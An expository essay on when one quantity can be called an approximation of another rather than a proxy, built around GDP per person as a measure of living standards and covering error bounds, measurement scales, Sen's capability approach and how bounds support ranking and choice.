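# Proxy and Approximation: When One Quantity Can Be Called an Approximation of Another

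## What the words "approximation" and "proxy" claim

An approximation is a value that stands in for another value and is close to it. A proxy is a quantity that people use in place of another because the two tend to go together. In everyday speech, and often in economics, people use "approximates" for both, as in "3.14 approximates pi" and "GDP per person approximates the standard of living". GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of what a country produces. Anyone can work out how far 3.14 is from pi, but the sentence about GDP doesn't give enough information to work out how wrong a judgment of living standards might be.

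Pi, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, begins 3.14159, so 3.14 is too small by a little under 0.0016, or about a twentieth of one percent. Using 3.14 to find the area of a round pond with a radius of 10 metres gives 314 square metres, which is too small by about a sixth of a square metre. We can tell the error is small without the later digits of pi, because Archimedes proved in the third century BC that pi lies between 223/71 and 22/7. Those limits put 3.14 within 0.003 of pi.

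The claim that GDP per person approximates the standard of living comes with no unit for the standard of living, no limit on the gap between the two, and no list of the countries and years for which that limit would hold. In 2012, GDP per person was 37,010 US dollars for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and about half that in Turkey and Mexico, according to the OECD's *GDP per capita* (2014). We cannot tell from the claim alone whether Mexico's standard of living was also about half the OECD level, or 40 percent of it, or 70 percent.

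### The basic terms

Suppose a man weighs 70 kilograms and his bathroom scale shows 71. The *target* is the quantity one wants to know, here his true weight. The *measure* is the quantity one has a number for, here the reading. The *error* is the difference between measure and target in a given case, here 1 kilogram, or 1.4 percent of the target.

The man on the scale cannot work out the error without already knowing his weight. But he can have an *error bound*, a number that the error is known not to exceed anywhere in a stated range of cases, called the *domain*. Suppose the manufacturer has tested the scale and established that it is never off by more than 2 kilograms for loads between 20 and 120 kilograms. A reading of 71 then means that the true weight is between 69 and 73. The guarantee does not cover a load of 150 kilograms, although the reading may still be right.

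In the strict sense, an *approximation* is a measure whose error against a defined target has a known and useful bound over a stated domain. The reading on this scale meets this definition.

Now suppose the scale breaks and the man goes by his waist size instead. Adults with larger waists tend to weigh more, so if his waist grows by 10 centimetres in a year, he has probably put on weight. But a short, stout man and a tall, lean one can have the same waist size and different weights. Waist size is a *proxy* for weight. A proxy is a measure that people use in place of a target because the two are associated, and the term doesn't imply an error bound.

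GDP per person needs the same care about what it measures. GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's glossary entry, BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, defines it equivalently as the value of output minus the value of the goods and services used up in producing it. Only final goods and services are included, so that nothing is counted twice. In an example from PNNL's *Gross Domestic Product*, a coat is counted, but its fabric, buttons and zip are not counted again. Statisticians built the accounts behind GDP to record economic activity. The international rulebook for those accounts is the System of National Accounts. The draft introduction to its 2025 edition, the United Nations' *Chapter 1*, acknowledges that people widely use GDP as an indicator of living standards, although the compilers routinely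 advise that it "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of well-being". In 1934, when the accounts were new, the economist Simon Kuznets warned the US Congress that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from its national income, as quoted by the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP 2026).

### The bounded-error requirement

The *bounded-error requirement* is the claim that a measure should go by the name of approximation only if it is one in the strict sense. It comes to four conditions:

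1. The measure and the target are both defined.
2. They share a scale, so that subtracting one from the other gives a meaningful number.
3. The error has a bound over a stated domain.
4. Somebody knows the bound, and it is small enough to be of use.

In symbols, let *m*(*x*) be the measure and *t*(*x*) the target in case *x*, let *D* be the domain and let *b* be the bound. The third condition is then

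|*m*(*x*) − *t*(*x*)| ≤ *b* for every *x* in *D*.

When a percentage is more natural, the right-hand side becomes *b* times the size of the target instead of *b*. The bound must hold for every case in the domain, so a measure that is very accurate on average but wildly wrong in one case does not meet a tight bound. Keeping the bound then requires shrinking the domain to exclude that case.

The third condition alone is easier to meet than it looks, because any finite list of cases has a largest error. If economists agreed on a number for the standard of living, on the same scale as GDP per person, the gap between the two would be widest in some country, and no other country's error would exceed it. That bound would be useful only to someone who knew its size, so the fourth condition requires a known bound. It also requires a small one, because large bounds are easy to find. A guess that every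 adult is 1.5 metres tall will always be off by less than 1.5 metres, but that bound is too large to be useful to a tailor.

How small the error must be depends on the purpose. Physicists often replace the sine of a small angle with the angle itself, in radians, and the error is at most the cube of the angle divided by six. At 0.1 radians, a little under six degrees, that is less than 0.0002. At 1 radian, about 57 degrees, the actual error is about 0.16, nearly a fifth of the sine. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use this substitution to argue that "close enough" varies with purpose without being arbitrary. Whether the error would show up in an astronomer's most refined measurements depends on the world and the instruments, not on the astronomer's taste.

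The four conditions have no single canonical source. Philosophers of science often ask for less. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, characterises an approximation simply as an inexact description of a target system. Theoretical computer science, however, has a convention very close to the requirement. *Approximation Algorithms*, a set of course notes from Dalhousie University, reserves the term for fast methods with a provable limit on how much worse their answer can be than the best possible one. Methods that tend to give good answers without such a proof are called heuristics.

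The notes' main example also shows how someone can bound an error without knowing the target. Take a network of points joined by lines, and look for the smallest set of points that touches every line. Finding the smallest set is, as far as anyone knows, impractical for large networks. But there is a quick substitute:

- Pick any line, then another that shares no endpoint with it, and carry on until no such line remains.
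- Take both endpoints of every line picked. If there are *k* of these lines, that makes 2*k* points.
- These points touch every line in the network, because a line that they missed would have been free to pick.

Any solution must contain at least one endpoint of each of the *k* lines, and no two of those lines share an endpoint, so every solution has at least *k* points. The substitute has 2*k* points, so it is never more than twice the size of the optimum, and we know this without computing the optimum. A factor of two is large, and on some networks the substitute is that far off. A heuristic might well do better on most networks, but it has no guarantee that covers all of them. Computer scientists reserve the name "approximation algorithm" for methods that have such a guarantee.

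### Chapman's account

The closest thing to a general statement of the requirement comes from David Chapman's unfinished book *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, published in part on his site Meaningness. Chapman says that for a numerical model to be approximately true, it must have a domain of applicability, within which it works well, and bounded error, a numerical measure of how wrong it might be inside that domain. The bound can be a fixed number or one that the user calculates from readily available information.

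His main example is an amplifier. The simplest model of one is a straight line:

*V*out = *μ* × *V*in + *V*0

Here *V*in is the input voltage, *V*out the output voltage, *μ* the amount of amplification, and *V*0 the output when the input is zero. Suppose that *μ* is 10, *V*0 is zero, and the amplifier cannot put out more than 12 volts. For an input of 1 volt, the model predicts 10 volts, and a good amplifier will deliver very nearly that. For an input of 3 volts, the model predicts 30, but the amplifier delivers at most 12. The measured curve is a smooth S, nowhere perfectly straight. The model's domain is the middle stretch of that curve, where an engineer can state the maximum difference between the curve and the model's straight line. Electric guitarists deliberately push their amplifiers outside this domain because they like the distortion. At even higher voltages, components melt, and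 there is no limit to how far the output can depart from the model.

Chapman's two parts correspond to the third and fourth conditions. He can take the first two conditions for granted, since input and output are both voltages that a meter can read.

He then argues that most useful knowledge is nothing like this. Approximation works for engineered devices largely because manufacturers build them to conform to the model. Elsewhere, people rely on statements that are true enough for a purpose, under conditions that nobody can list in full. He points out that a stretch of DNA may be "sort of" a gene, but it is never a gene to within an error bound. Medicinal chemists avoid molecules heavier than 500 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) because they are mostly too big to make good drugs. This is a good rule, but it has exceptions that no numerical bound limits.

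The difference matters when someone draws a conclusion about a single case. In Meaningness, Chapman supposes that the sentence "all ravens are black" is only pretty much true. If that means every raven is a very dark grey, then a raven called Huginn is pretty much black too. If it means most ravens are perfectly black and a few are magenta, Huginn may not be black at all. The first reading works like a bounded error because it limits how far any one raven can be from black, whereas the second describes only a tendency across the flock.

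It is less clear how much of this applies to GDP. Chapman supports "most" with well-chosen examples rather than a count, and many of the examples are classifications, such as whether something is a gene, which have no numerical error. GDP per person is a number, and if the standard of living could be turned into one too, we could at least test whether the pair meets the bounded-error requirement.

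### Why the choice of word matters

Calling GDP per person an approximation of the standard of living suggests that there is a known limit on how far apart the two can be, or at least that somebody could supply one. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the standard of living has a dollar value and that GDP per person is always within 3 percent of it. If GDP per person is $40,000 in one country and $44,000 in another, the poorer country's standard of living is at most about $41,200 and the richer country's is at least about $42,700, so people in the richer country certainly live better. With a limit of 10 percent, the two ranges overlap, and either country could have the higher standard of living. With no limit, the most anyone can say is that the richer country probably has the higher standard of living, and how probable that is depends on how closely the two quantities are correlated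 among similar countries.

Many economists and commentators choose weaker words. The Cato Institute, a think tank, calls inflation-adjusted GDP per person "a good proxy for standards of living". In *'Metrics Monday* (2015), a post on his blog, the economist Marc Bellemare says that it is "really only a proxy" and complains that researchers often treat proxies as the thing they are interested in. His remedy is careful language, so when he and his co-authors studied female genital cutting, they wrote of respondents "who report having undergone" it, because nobody had physically verified the reports. A textbook chapter, OpenStax's *How Well GDP Measures the Well-Being of Society*, is less consistent. It says that GDP does not measure the standard of living "with any precision" and calls it a "rough-and-ready measure", but a few paragraphs later it says that GDP gives "a rough estimate" of the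 standard of living. Calling it an estimate implies that it could be off by some amount, but the chapter doesn't say how much.

GDP per person is still useful. OpenStax also notes that in most countries, a significantly higher figure is associated with better education, health and environmental protection. A charity with only a list of countries by GDP per person would do well to start at the bottom when looking for people in need. For that, it would need only an association strong enough to make the bottom of the list a better place to look than the top. It would also need an error bound before telling a particular country near the cut-off that its people were too well off to qualify.

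Chapman thinks loose talk of approximation is harmless as long as everyone understands that the word is being used loosely. He calls it misleading and "occasionally catastrophic" to take the word literally and assume that the figure is accurate to within some limit.

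## Both quantities must be defined and share a scale

The first two conditions of the bounded-error requirement are that both quantities are defined and that they share a scale. It is hard to show that GDP per person and the standard of living meet these conditions, because people who have tried to define the standard of living disagree about what kind of number it should be, or whether it should be a single number at all.

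### Ranks, differences and ratios

For seven years in the 1930s, a committee of British scientists argued about whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens thought that they were really disagreeing about the word "measurement". Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing any information. Some numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. The other three types say more:

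- An *ordinal scale* records order and nothing else. The scale of mineral hardness gives harder minerals higher numbers. Any relabelling that keeps the order will do, so 1, 2, 3 could just as well be 1, 2, 300.
- An *interval scale* also makes differences comparable. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the gap between 20 and 30. The zero is a convention, and converting to Fahrenheit moves it.
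- A *ratio scale* has a true zero, so only the unit can change, as when inches become centimetres. Lengths and weights are on ratio scales.

Suppose a panel of experts ranks three imaginary countries by standard of living, with Aldia first, Borland second and Cassia third, and tells us nothing more. GDP per person is $40,000 in Aldia, $46,000 in Borland and $20,000 in Cassia. We can't calculate how far off the figure for Borland is, because subtracting "second" from $46,000 doesn't give a number. Turning GDP per person into a ranking doesn't fix this, because the size of the error then depends on how the panel labels its ranks. Borland would come first instead of second, which is an error of 1 if the labels are 1, 2 and 3, but 49 if they are 1, 50 and 51. The panel's ranking doesn't show whether Aldia and Borland are almost level or far apart, so we can report only that GDP per person puts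 one of the three pairs of countries in the wrong order.

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) includes this limit in its *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which it publishes on behalf of eight international organisations. The entry on rankings, JCGM's *Ordinal quantity*, gives the octane number of petrol and a zero-to-five pain scale as examples, and states that their differences and ratios "have no physical meaning". The draft of the next edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), goes further and defines quantities by the kinds of comparison they allow, but it still counts ordinal properties as measurable quantities. The panel has therefore measured a quantity, but it is meaningless to say that GDP per person differs from that quantity by 10 percent.

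On an interval scale, an error can be stated in units but not meaningfully as a percentage. If the temperature is 20 degrees Celsius and a thermometer shows 22, the error is 2 degrees. That is 10 percent of the true temperature in Celsius but about 5 percent in Fahrenheit, where the two temperatures are 68 and 71.6. A bound such as "within 10 percent of the standard of living" therefore makes sense only if the standard of living is measured on a scale with a true zero.

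Many statisticians dislike Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use as a guide for designing statistical software. Stevens admitted that averaging ordinal data, though strictly improper, often gives fruitful results. This dispute is about which calculations are worth running. It doesn't help with Borland, because no calculation on the panel's ranking can recover a distance the panel never recorded.

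### Converting welfare into dollars

Suppose the panel now scores each country's welfare from 0 to 100, with equal steps meaning equal gains, and Borland gets 62. Subtracting 62 from Borland's GDP per person gives 45,938 if GDP is measured in dollars and minus 16 if it is measured in thousands of dollars, so even the sign of the "error" depends on the choice of unit.

To get a real error, we have to convert one quantity to the other's scale. For example, we could find the income that would make life in some reference country as good as life in Borland. If that income is $35,000, GDP per person overstates Borland's standard of living by $11,000. The consumption-equivalent welfare measure of the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow is a conversion of this general kind.

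Sharing a unit is not enough to make one quantity an approximation of another. Energy and the turning force on a bolt are both measured in units of force times distance, but by convention they are different kinds of quantity, as ISO's *1 Quantities and units* notes. Similarly, a cheeseburger's price and the consumer's surplus from eating it (the most the buyer would have paid, minus the price) are both in dollars, but nobody would call the price a bad measurement of the surplus just because the two figures differ.

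The conversion also requires a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how many dollars make up for a shorter life. The philosopher John Broome, reviewing Amartya Sen's *On Ethics and Economics* in the London Review of Books, argued that comparing what is good for different people is inherently evaluative as well as factual. Two people with the same data on Borland could therefore convert its score of 62 into different dollar figures without either making a mistake.

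### Definitional uncertainty

A quantity can have a clear unit and still be loosely defined. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, so a one-metre steel bar is about 0.12 millimetres longer at 25 degrees than at 15. Unless a temperature is given, no instrument can determine "the length of the bar" to a thousandth of a millimetre. Toolmakers, unlike builders, need that precision, so they have to include a temperature in the definition.

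JCGM calls this *definitional uncertainty*, the part of the uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition" of the quantity. It is the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of the quantity can achieve in practice, and it changes when the definition changes. The companion guide, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), usually known as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, uses an older name for it, "intrinsic uncertainty".

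The vocabulary defines a true value as any value "consistent with the definition of a quantity", according to slides on its third edition published by IMEKO, the international confederation for measurement science. A loose definition is consistent with several values, and any of them could equally be the correct result of the measurement.

"The standard of living in Mexico in 2012" is much less precisely defined than "the length of the bar". We would have to decide whether we mean the average resident or the typical one, whether to count unpaid work, leisure, safety or the risk of dying young, and how much weight to give each. A national statistics office could not settle these questions even by recording every sale in the country without error.

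Historians and economists define the standard of living in very different ways. McCants (2025), in *The pursuit of well-being*, found wide agreement that a higher standard of living is better than a lower one, but very little agreement beyond that. She quotes the economists Rebecca Diamond and Enrico Moretti, who define it as "the amount of market-based consumption that residents are able to afford". That definition easily meets both conditions because it makes the target a sum of money, which we can subtract from GDP per person. McCants finds measures of material wealth too narrow and wants to include length of life, mental capabilities, security, a part in government, and whatever people in a given time and place need to be sociable.

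### Sen's account of the standard of living

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument against defining the standard of living in money. In *The Standard of Living*, two lectures given at Cambridge, Sen (1985) argued that the standard of living consists in what people manage to do and be. He rejected the views that it consists in *opulence* (what people own and can buy) or *utility* (their happiness, or getting what they want).

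Sen argues against equating the standard of living with opulence by describing two poor people. One has the higher income and eats more, but also has a fast metabolism and a parasite, and so is more undernourished than the other. Sen thinks the richer person obviously does not have the higher standard of living. He also cites Britain, where the death rate fell steadily between about 1780 and 1820 while measures of working-class opulence barely rose. Over the next twenty years, opulence seems to have risen a little, but the death rate went up.

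Economists use "utility" in three senses, and Sen finds a problem with each:

- *Pleasure.* Religion or propaganda can make a poor, ill and overworked person content. Contentment doesn't give that person a high standard of living.
- *Getting what one desires.* People with no hope of a better life learn to want less, so a satisfied desire may be a sign of low expectations.
- *Choice.* People often choose things for the sake of a cause or a relative. And because each person makes only their own choices, watching them doesn't tell us whose life is better.

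Sen uses *functionings* to mean the things people achieve, such as being well nourished, and *capabilities* to mean their ability to achieve them. He counts both, though he gives most weight to the life a person actually leads. He would not describe the situations of two equally starved people as the same if one is fasting for religious reasons and the other has no food.

This makes any conversion into dollars harder. Sen borrows Adam Smith's example of the ability to appear in public without shame. The clothes and shoes this requires depend on local custom and cost more where most people are rich. So $1,000 buys different amounts of this capability in different countries, and a single exchange rate between dollars and living standards would be wrong in most of them.

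If the standard of living is defined as affordable consumption, the person with the parasite is living better than someone who is less hungry and less ill. Few people who ask about living standards want that answer, which is a problem for an economist who uses that definition and replies that Sen has changed the subject. Sen accepts that relevance and ease of use really do conflict here. He prefers a rough answer to the right question, and asks why we must "reject being vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong".

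### Incomplete orderings

Sen's target has many parts, and he doesn't think we can always add them up. One life is better than another if it has more of one valuable thing and no less of any other. Sen calls the ranking this rule produces the *dominance partial ordering*. It is partial because it leaves some pairs unranked, such as when one life is longer and the other is freer.

Sen's main example is China and India around 1980. Life expectancy was 67 in China and 55 in India, and more than two-thirds of Chinese people could read, compared with about a third of Indians. But China had suffered a major famine in 1959–61, which India had avoided, and it gave its citizens less access to news. Sen judges China clearly ahead on many of the more important functionings, but dominance alone would not rank the two countries, since each is ahead on something.

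The income figures looked more definite, but they contradicted each other. World Bank tables put China's national product per person 19 percent above India's in 1982, and its growth over the previous 22 years at 5.0 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent for India. Those rates imply that India was about 85 percent ahead in 1960. (Sen writes 54 percent, which is China's level as a share of India's.) The economist Simon Kuznets, however, had estimated that China was about 20 percent ahead in 1958.

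To rank more pairs of countries, Sen suggests giving each part of the standard of living a range of possible weights. One country has the higher standard of living if it comes out ahead under every choice of weights within those ranges. Narrower ranges settle more comparisons, but some may stay open, which Sen does not consider a great failure.

Giving every country a score to close the gaps could produce what the pseudonymous writer cousin_it calls "fake numbers" in *True numbers and fake numbers*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. In the post, mass is a "true number" because people measure it and use the results, while utility is a "fake number" because people prove theorems about it without ever measuring it. The post offers two tests for a true number. Different ways of measuring it should agree, to the third decimal place in the post's example. When they disagree, people should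 look for the mistake instead of calling both methods equally valid.

The demand for three decimal places is too strict, since a bathroom scale would fail it. A better test is the other one, whether a disagreement between two measurements suggests that one of them is faulty. Someone whose two bathroom scales show 71 and 78 kilograms assumes that at least one is faulty. But nobody assumes this about income and life expectancy when Borland ranks ahead of Aldia on the first and behind it on the second.

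A commenter on the post explains where many fake numbers come from. When we can compare some things but not others, we can always assign numbers that respect every comparison we are sure of. But doing so also ranks all the remaining pairs, and we may not notice that we made up those rankings, because they contradict nothing we believed. In the commenter's example, someone with no view about whether eating ice cream or solving a crossword is better may give each a score, and one will then outrank the other.

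The same thing happens with countries. Suppose country P is better than Q and R in every respect, while Q and R each beat the other in something. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for P, Q and R fit everything we know, and so do scores of 3, 1 and 2. A measure that ranks Q above R matches the first set but not the second, so whether it makes an "error" on that pair depends on an arbitrary choice of scores. Another commenter replies that utility is more than an ordering, because an ideally consistent person's choices among gambles would put it on an interval scale. Others in the thread doubt that real people are consistent enough for this to work. Even if they were, the scale would have no natural zero, so percentage errors would be meaningless.

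### Vague targets and their precise versions

Requiring a defined target may seem too strict, because people often approximate vague ones. "About half the crowd was bald" can be true and informative, although nobody has defined how little hair makes a person bald. If a claim like that is a good approximation, then GDP per person can approximate the standard of living before anyone defines it.

The example works only because the vagueness of "bald" makes little difference. In a crowd of 200, 90 people might be bald if the word means having no hair on top, 104 if a palm-sized bald patch is enough, and 112 if it is enough for the scalp to show through. Those shares are 45, 52 and 56 percent, so "half" is off by at most 6 percentage points. If the counts had been 10, 104 and 170, "about half" would have been true under the second definition and badly wrong under the other two.

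We can keep the first condition and still allow for vagueness. To do this, we list the admissible precise versions of the target, meaning those a competent user of the word could accept, and check whether one useful bound holds for all of them. This is similar to supervaluationism in the philosophy of language, on which a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise. Sen's ranges of weights work in much the same way.

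We can try this on Aldia, Borland and Cassia. Let *y* be GDP per person and *h* life expectancy in years. Suppose, to keep things simple, that only income and health matter, and define the standard of living as

*t* = *y* × (*h*/80)^*w*

This is the income that would make life equally good in a place where people live to 80. The power *w* is the weight on health. When *w* is 1, losing one percent of life expectancy is as bad as losing one percent of income, and when *w* is 3, it is about as bad as losing three percent of income. The table gives the error as a share of the target.

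| Country | GDP per person | Life expectancy | Target if *w* = 1 | Error | Target if *w* = 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldia | $40,000 | 80 | $40,000 | 0% | $40,000 | 0% |
| Borland | $46,000 | 72 | $41,400 | 11% | $33,500 | 37% |
| Cassia | $20,000 | 84 | $21,000 | 5% | $23,200 | 14% |

With the light weight on health, GDP per person is within 15 percent of the target in all three countries. With the heavy weight, it differs from the target by 37 percent in Borland. Borland ranks ahead of Aldia under the light weighting and behind it under the heavy one, so anyone who accepts both weightings has to leave that pair unranked. Cassia ranks last under both. The gap of nearly $8,000 between Borland's two targets is definitional uncertainty, and better records of births and deaths would not reduce it.

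If every weight from 1 to 3 is admissible, we can say only that GDP per person is within 38 percent of the target in these countries. That bound is too weak on its own to show that Aldia has a higher standard of living than Cassia, even though Aldia's GDP per person is twice Cassia's. If people agreed that the weight lies between 1 and 1.3, the 15 percent bound would hold for every remaining version, and Borland would rank above Aldia in all of them.

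The difficulty is agreeing on which versions to list. Versions of "bald" differ by a few hairs, and most speakers would accept any of them. Sen distinguishes two ways in which the standard of living is plural. It has several parts, such as health and nourishment, and there are rival views of what it is, such as opulence, happiness and functionings. A range of weights deals with the parts but not with the rival views, whose defenders think the others are wrong. No useful bound covers affordable consumption, happiness and functionings together, and they probably have no common scale. Listing only one of them means taking a side about what makes a life go well, which is reasonable as long as the claim about approximation names the version it is about.

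### Measuring something nobody can observe

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem for decades, because they want to measure things like anxiety and intelligence that nobody can observe directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the most influential answer, *construct validation*, in their 1955 paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A researcher sets out a theory of how the target relates to other things, devises a measure, and checks whether the measure behaves as the theory predicts. For example, scores on a happiness questionnaire should rise with contentment but not with depression. No single study is conclusive, but confidence in the measure grows as more studies find the predicted pattern.

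GDP per person would do fairly well under construct validation. Most theories predict that a higher standard of living goes with longer lives and more schooling, and higher GDP per person broadly does too. But construct validation doesn't put the measure and the target on the same scale. Doubling every score on the happiness questionnaire wouldn't change its correlations with contentment and depression, so we can't tell from those correlations whether any particular score is too high.

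Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden took a stricter, realist view in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), arguing that a test is a valid measure of an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A thermometer meets this condition because heat makes the liquid expand. GDP per person does not seem to meet it as a measure of the standard of living. If Sen is right, causation runs mainly the other way, from goods and income to the lives people lead with them. Healthier and better-educated people do produce more, but GDP per person also depends on much else, such as the price of a country's oil.

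The bounded-error requirement can be met without a causal link between the target and the measure. We can bound the error in 3.14, even though pi has no influence on the digits that anyone writes down. But like the realist view, the requirement needs a target that we can specify separately from the measure. If a researcher defines the standard of living as whatever GDP per person measures, the error is zero by definition, and the researcher can no longer learn anything about people's lives by asking how accurate GDP per person is.

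## What kind of error bound is enough

Once a measure and a target share a scale, we can subtract one from the other and ask how large the difference can get. The sine of a small angle is a good model case, because the bound on its error has a short proof. For any angle *x* in radians,

|*x* − sin *x*| ≤ |*x*|³/6.

The proof starts from the fact that a cosine is at most 1. Suppose *x* is positive. The area under the cosine curve from 0 to *x* is sin *x*, and the area under a line of height 1 is *x*, so sin *x* ≤ *x*. Taking areas under both sides gives 1 − cos *x* ≤ *x*²/2, and taking areas again gives *x* − sin *x* ≤ *x*³/6. The same bound on the size of the error holds for negative angles, because changing the sign of an angle only changes the sign of its sine.

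This bound depends on the angle, which Chapman allows in Meaningness as long as the user can easily calculate the bound. A fixed bound requires a specified range of angles. For angles up to 0.5 radians, the error is at most 0.021. For angles up to 3 radians, the bound is 4.5, which is useless because every sine lies between −1 and 1.

### Four ways to state an error

The sine formula limits the error in every single case. People often know something weaker about a measure, and they may state it in the same words. "Accurate to within 2" could refer to any of the first three of these:

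- *Maximum error.* This is the largest value of |*m*(*x*) − *t*(*x*)| for any case *x* in the domain.
- *Average error.* Add up |*m*(*x*) − *t*(*x*)| over all *n* cases and divide by *n*.
- *Error with a stated probability.* For a 95 percent margin *b*, the probability that |*m*(*x*) − *t*(*x*)| ≤ *b* is at least 0.95.
- *Error that vanishes in a limit.* The difference *m*(*x*) − *t*(*x*), or its size as a share of *t*(*x*), tends to zero as *x* grows.

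Suppose a district has 1,000 wells. The target is the percentage of days last year on which each well's water was safe, and the measure is the reading from a sensor in the well. The sensors are exactly right in 999 wells, but the last one is stuck at 100, although that well's water was safe on only 20 percent of days. The maximum error is 80 percentage points, but the average error is 0.08. For a well picked at random, the 95 percent margin is zero. If the district keeps adding wells with perfect sensors, the average error tends to zero while the maximum stays at 80.

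How error is measured also affects which approximation is best. The entry *approximation* in the online encyclopedia PlanetMath (rspuzio, 2013) mentions both keeping the error below a fixed amount throughout an interval and fitting by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. If a target is 0 in 99 cases and 100 in one, the single number that fits it best by least squares is 1, which is off by 1 in 99 cases and by 99 in the other. The number that minimises the maximum error is 50, which is off by 50 in every case.

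Knowing that an error vanishes in a limit may not help us judge its size in the case we care about. For example, the prime number theorem guarantees that if we estimate the number of primes up to *N* by dividing *N* by its natural logarithm, the percentage error approaches zero as *N* grows. There are 25 primes up to 100, and the formula gives 21.7, which is 13 percent too low. There are 78,498 up to a million, and the formula gives about 72,400, which is 8 percent too low. The percentage error has shrunk, but the absolute error has grown from about 3 to about 6,100. The theorem alone doesn't bound the error at any particular *N*, so it would still be true if the formula were badly wrong for every number anyone will ever use.

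The logarithmic integral, a better formula for the number of primes up to *N*, is too high by only about 130 at a million. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is less than √*N* × ln *N* / 8π for every *N* from 2,657 upwards, which is about 550 at a million. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 while working with the company's model Claude. If that proof is correct, Schoenfeld's bound holds unconditionally.

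The same formula shows why a list of examples isn't enough to establish a bound. It overestimates the number of primes up to *N* for every large *N* that anyone has checked directly, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it becomes an underestimate infinitely often. The first known reversal is near a number with 317 digits.

### Trivial bounds

A guess of 50 for any percentage is never wrong by more than 50 points, and this bound can be proven without any data. If a bound like that were enough, any quantity would count as an approximation of any other on the same scale.

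We can judge an error bound by comparing it with the spread of the target. If we know that the target always lies between *L* and *U*, the midpoint is never off by more than (*U* − *L*)/2. A measure's bound tells us something new only if it is smaller than that. Suppose literacy lies between 96 and 100 percent in one group of countries and between 30 and 100 percent in another. In the first group, a survey accurate to within 3 points has a weaker guarantee than a guess of 98, which is never off by more than 2. In the second group, the midpoint guess of 65 can be off by 35 points, so the same survey is very informative. Similarly, we should compare a measure's average error with the average error from guessing the same typical value every time.

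An error bound can be small compared with the spread of the values and still be too large for the decision that depends on them. Suppose a charity sends vaccines to any district where fewer than 60 percent of children have had them, and its figures are accurate to within 5 points. A figure of 50 or 70 is enough to decide, but a figure between 55 and 65 is not. Even if vaccination rates range from 10 to 95 percent, so that 5 points is small by comparison, the charity needs a tighter bound if most districts are near 60.

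No single percentage can be the standard for a good approximation. Norton remarks that an error of 10 percent may be good in one context and "an egregious mismatch" in another. A useful bound must therefore be smaller than the error of an uninformed guess, and small compared with the difference that matters for the purpose.

### Ranking and choosing

A maximum bound lets us draw conclusions about particular cases. Suppose the measure is never more than *e* away from the target, and case A has a higher measured value than case B. A's target is at least *m*(A) − *e*, and B's is at most *m*(B) + *e*. Subtracting gives

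*t*(A) − *t*(B) ≥ *m*(A) − *m*(B) − 2*e*.

If the measured values differ by more than 2*e*, the right-hand side is positive, so A's true value is higher. With a bound of 3 points, measured literacy rates of 70 and 62 percent are enough to rank two countries, since the first country's true rate is at least 67 and the second's is at most 65. Rates of 70 and 66 are not enough, because the true rates could be 67 and 69.

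Often we want to choose the best case and don't care about the rest of the ranking. Let A now be the case with the highest measured value, and let B be the case with the highest target. Then

*t*(A) ≥ *m*(A) − *e* ≥ *m*(B) − *e* ≥ *t*(B) − 2*e*.

The middle step holds because A has the highest measured value. So if we choose by the measure, we may not get the best case, but its target value will be at most 2*e* below the highest possible, however many cases there are and however close together they lie.

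Percentage bounds work the same way, with ratios in place of differences. If the measure is always within a fraction *b* of the target, A's target is certainly higher than B's when *m*(A) is more than (1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*) times *m*(B). For a bound of 10 percent, that ratio is 1.22, and the option with the highest measured value has a target at most 18 percent below the best. For the 38 percent bound on GDP per person in the imaginary countries Aldia and Cassia, the ratio is 2.23, which is why a GDP per person twice as high was not enough to show which country had the higher standard of living.

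These rules assume the worst possible pattern of errors. A scale that always reads 2 kilograms too high still ranks people correctly by weight, even if they differ by only a few grams. But to rely on that, we have to know that the scale always makes this error, and then we can correct it by subtracting 2 kilograms from each reading.

### What a small average error allows

Both rules fail if we replace the maximum error with the average. In the example of the 1,000 wells, suppose the 999 with working sensors were safe on between 30 and 90 percent of days. An official who wants the safest well for a new clinic would choose the one with the highest reading, which is the stuck sensor's 100. That well is the worst in the district, 70 points below the best, even though twice the average error is only 0.16 points. The ranking rule also fails, because the stuck sensor's reading is 10 points above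 the next highest but its well is less safe.

One faulty sensor in a thousand would be harmless if the official picked a well at random. Picking the highest reading makes her much more likely to choose a sensor that reads too high. This is one of the effects people call Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a goal.

A small average error is still useful for some purposes. If the average error across the district's wells is 0.08 points, the average reading can't differ from the true average by more than 0.08, so an official who only wants to know how the district as a whole is doing can trust it. The average error also limits how common large errors are. At most 1 percent of the wells can be off by 8 points or more, because any larger share would push the average error above 0.08. With few cases, the average error also gives a usable maximum. If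 it is 1 point across three countries, no country can be off by more than 3.

### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

Most error bounds outside pure mathematics hold only with some probability. A pollster who gives a margin of 3 points usually means that the sampling method would put the estimate within 3 points of the truth 95 percent of the time. Requiring certainty would be far too strict, because it would rule out nearly every survey.

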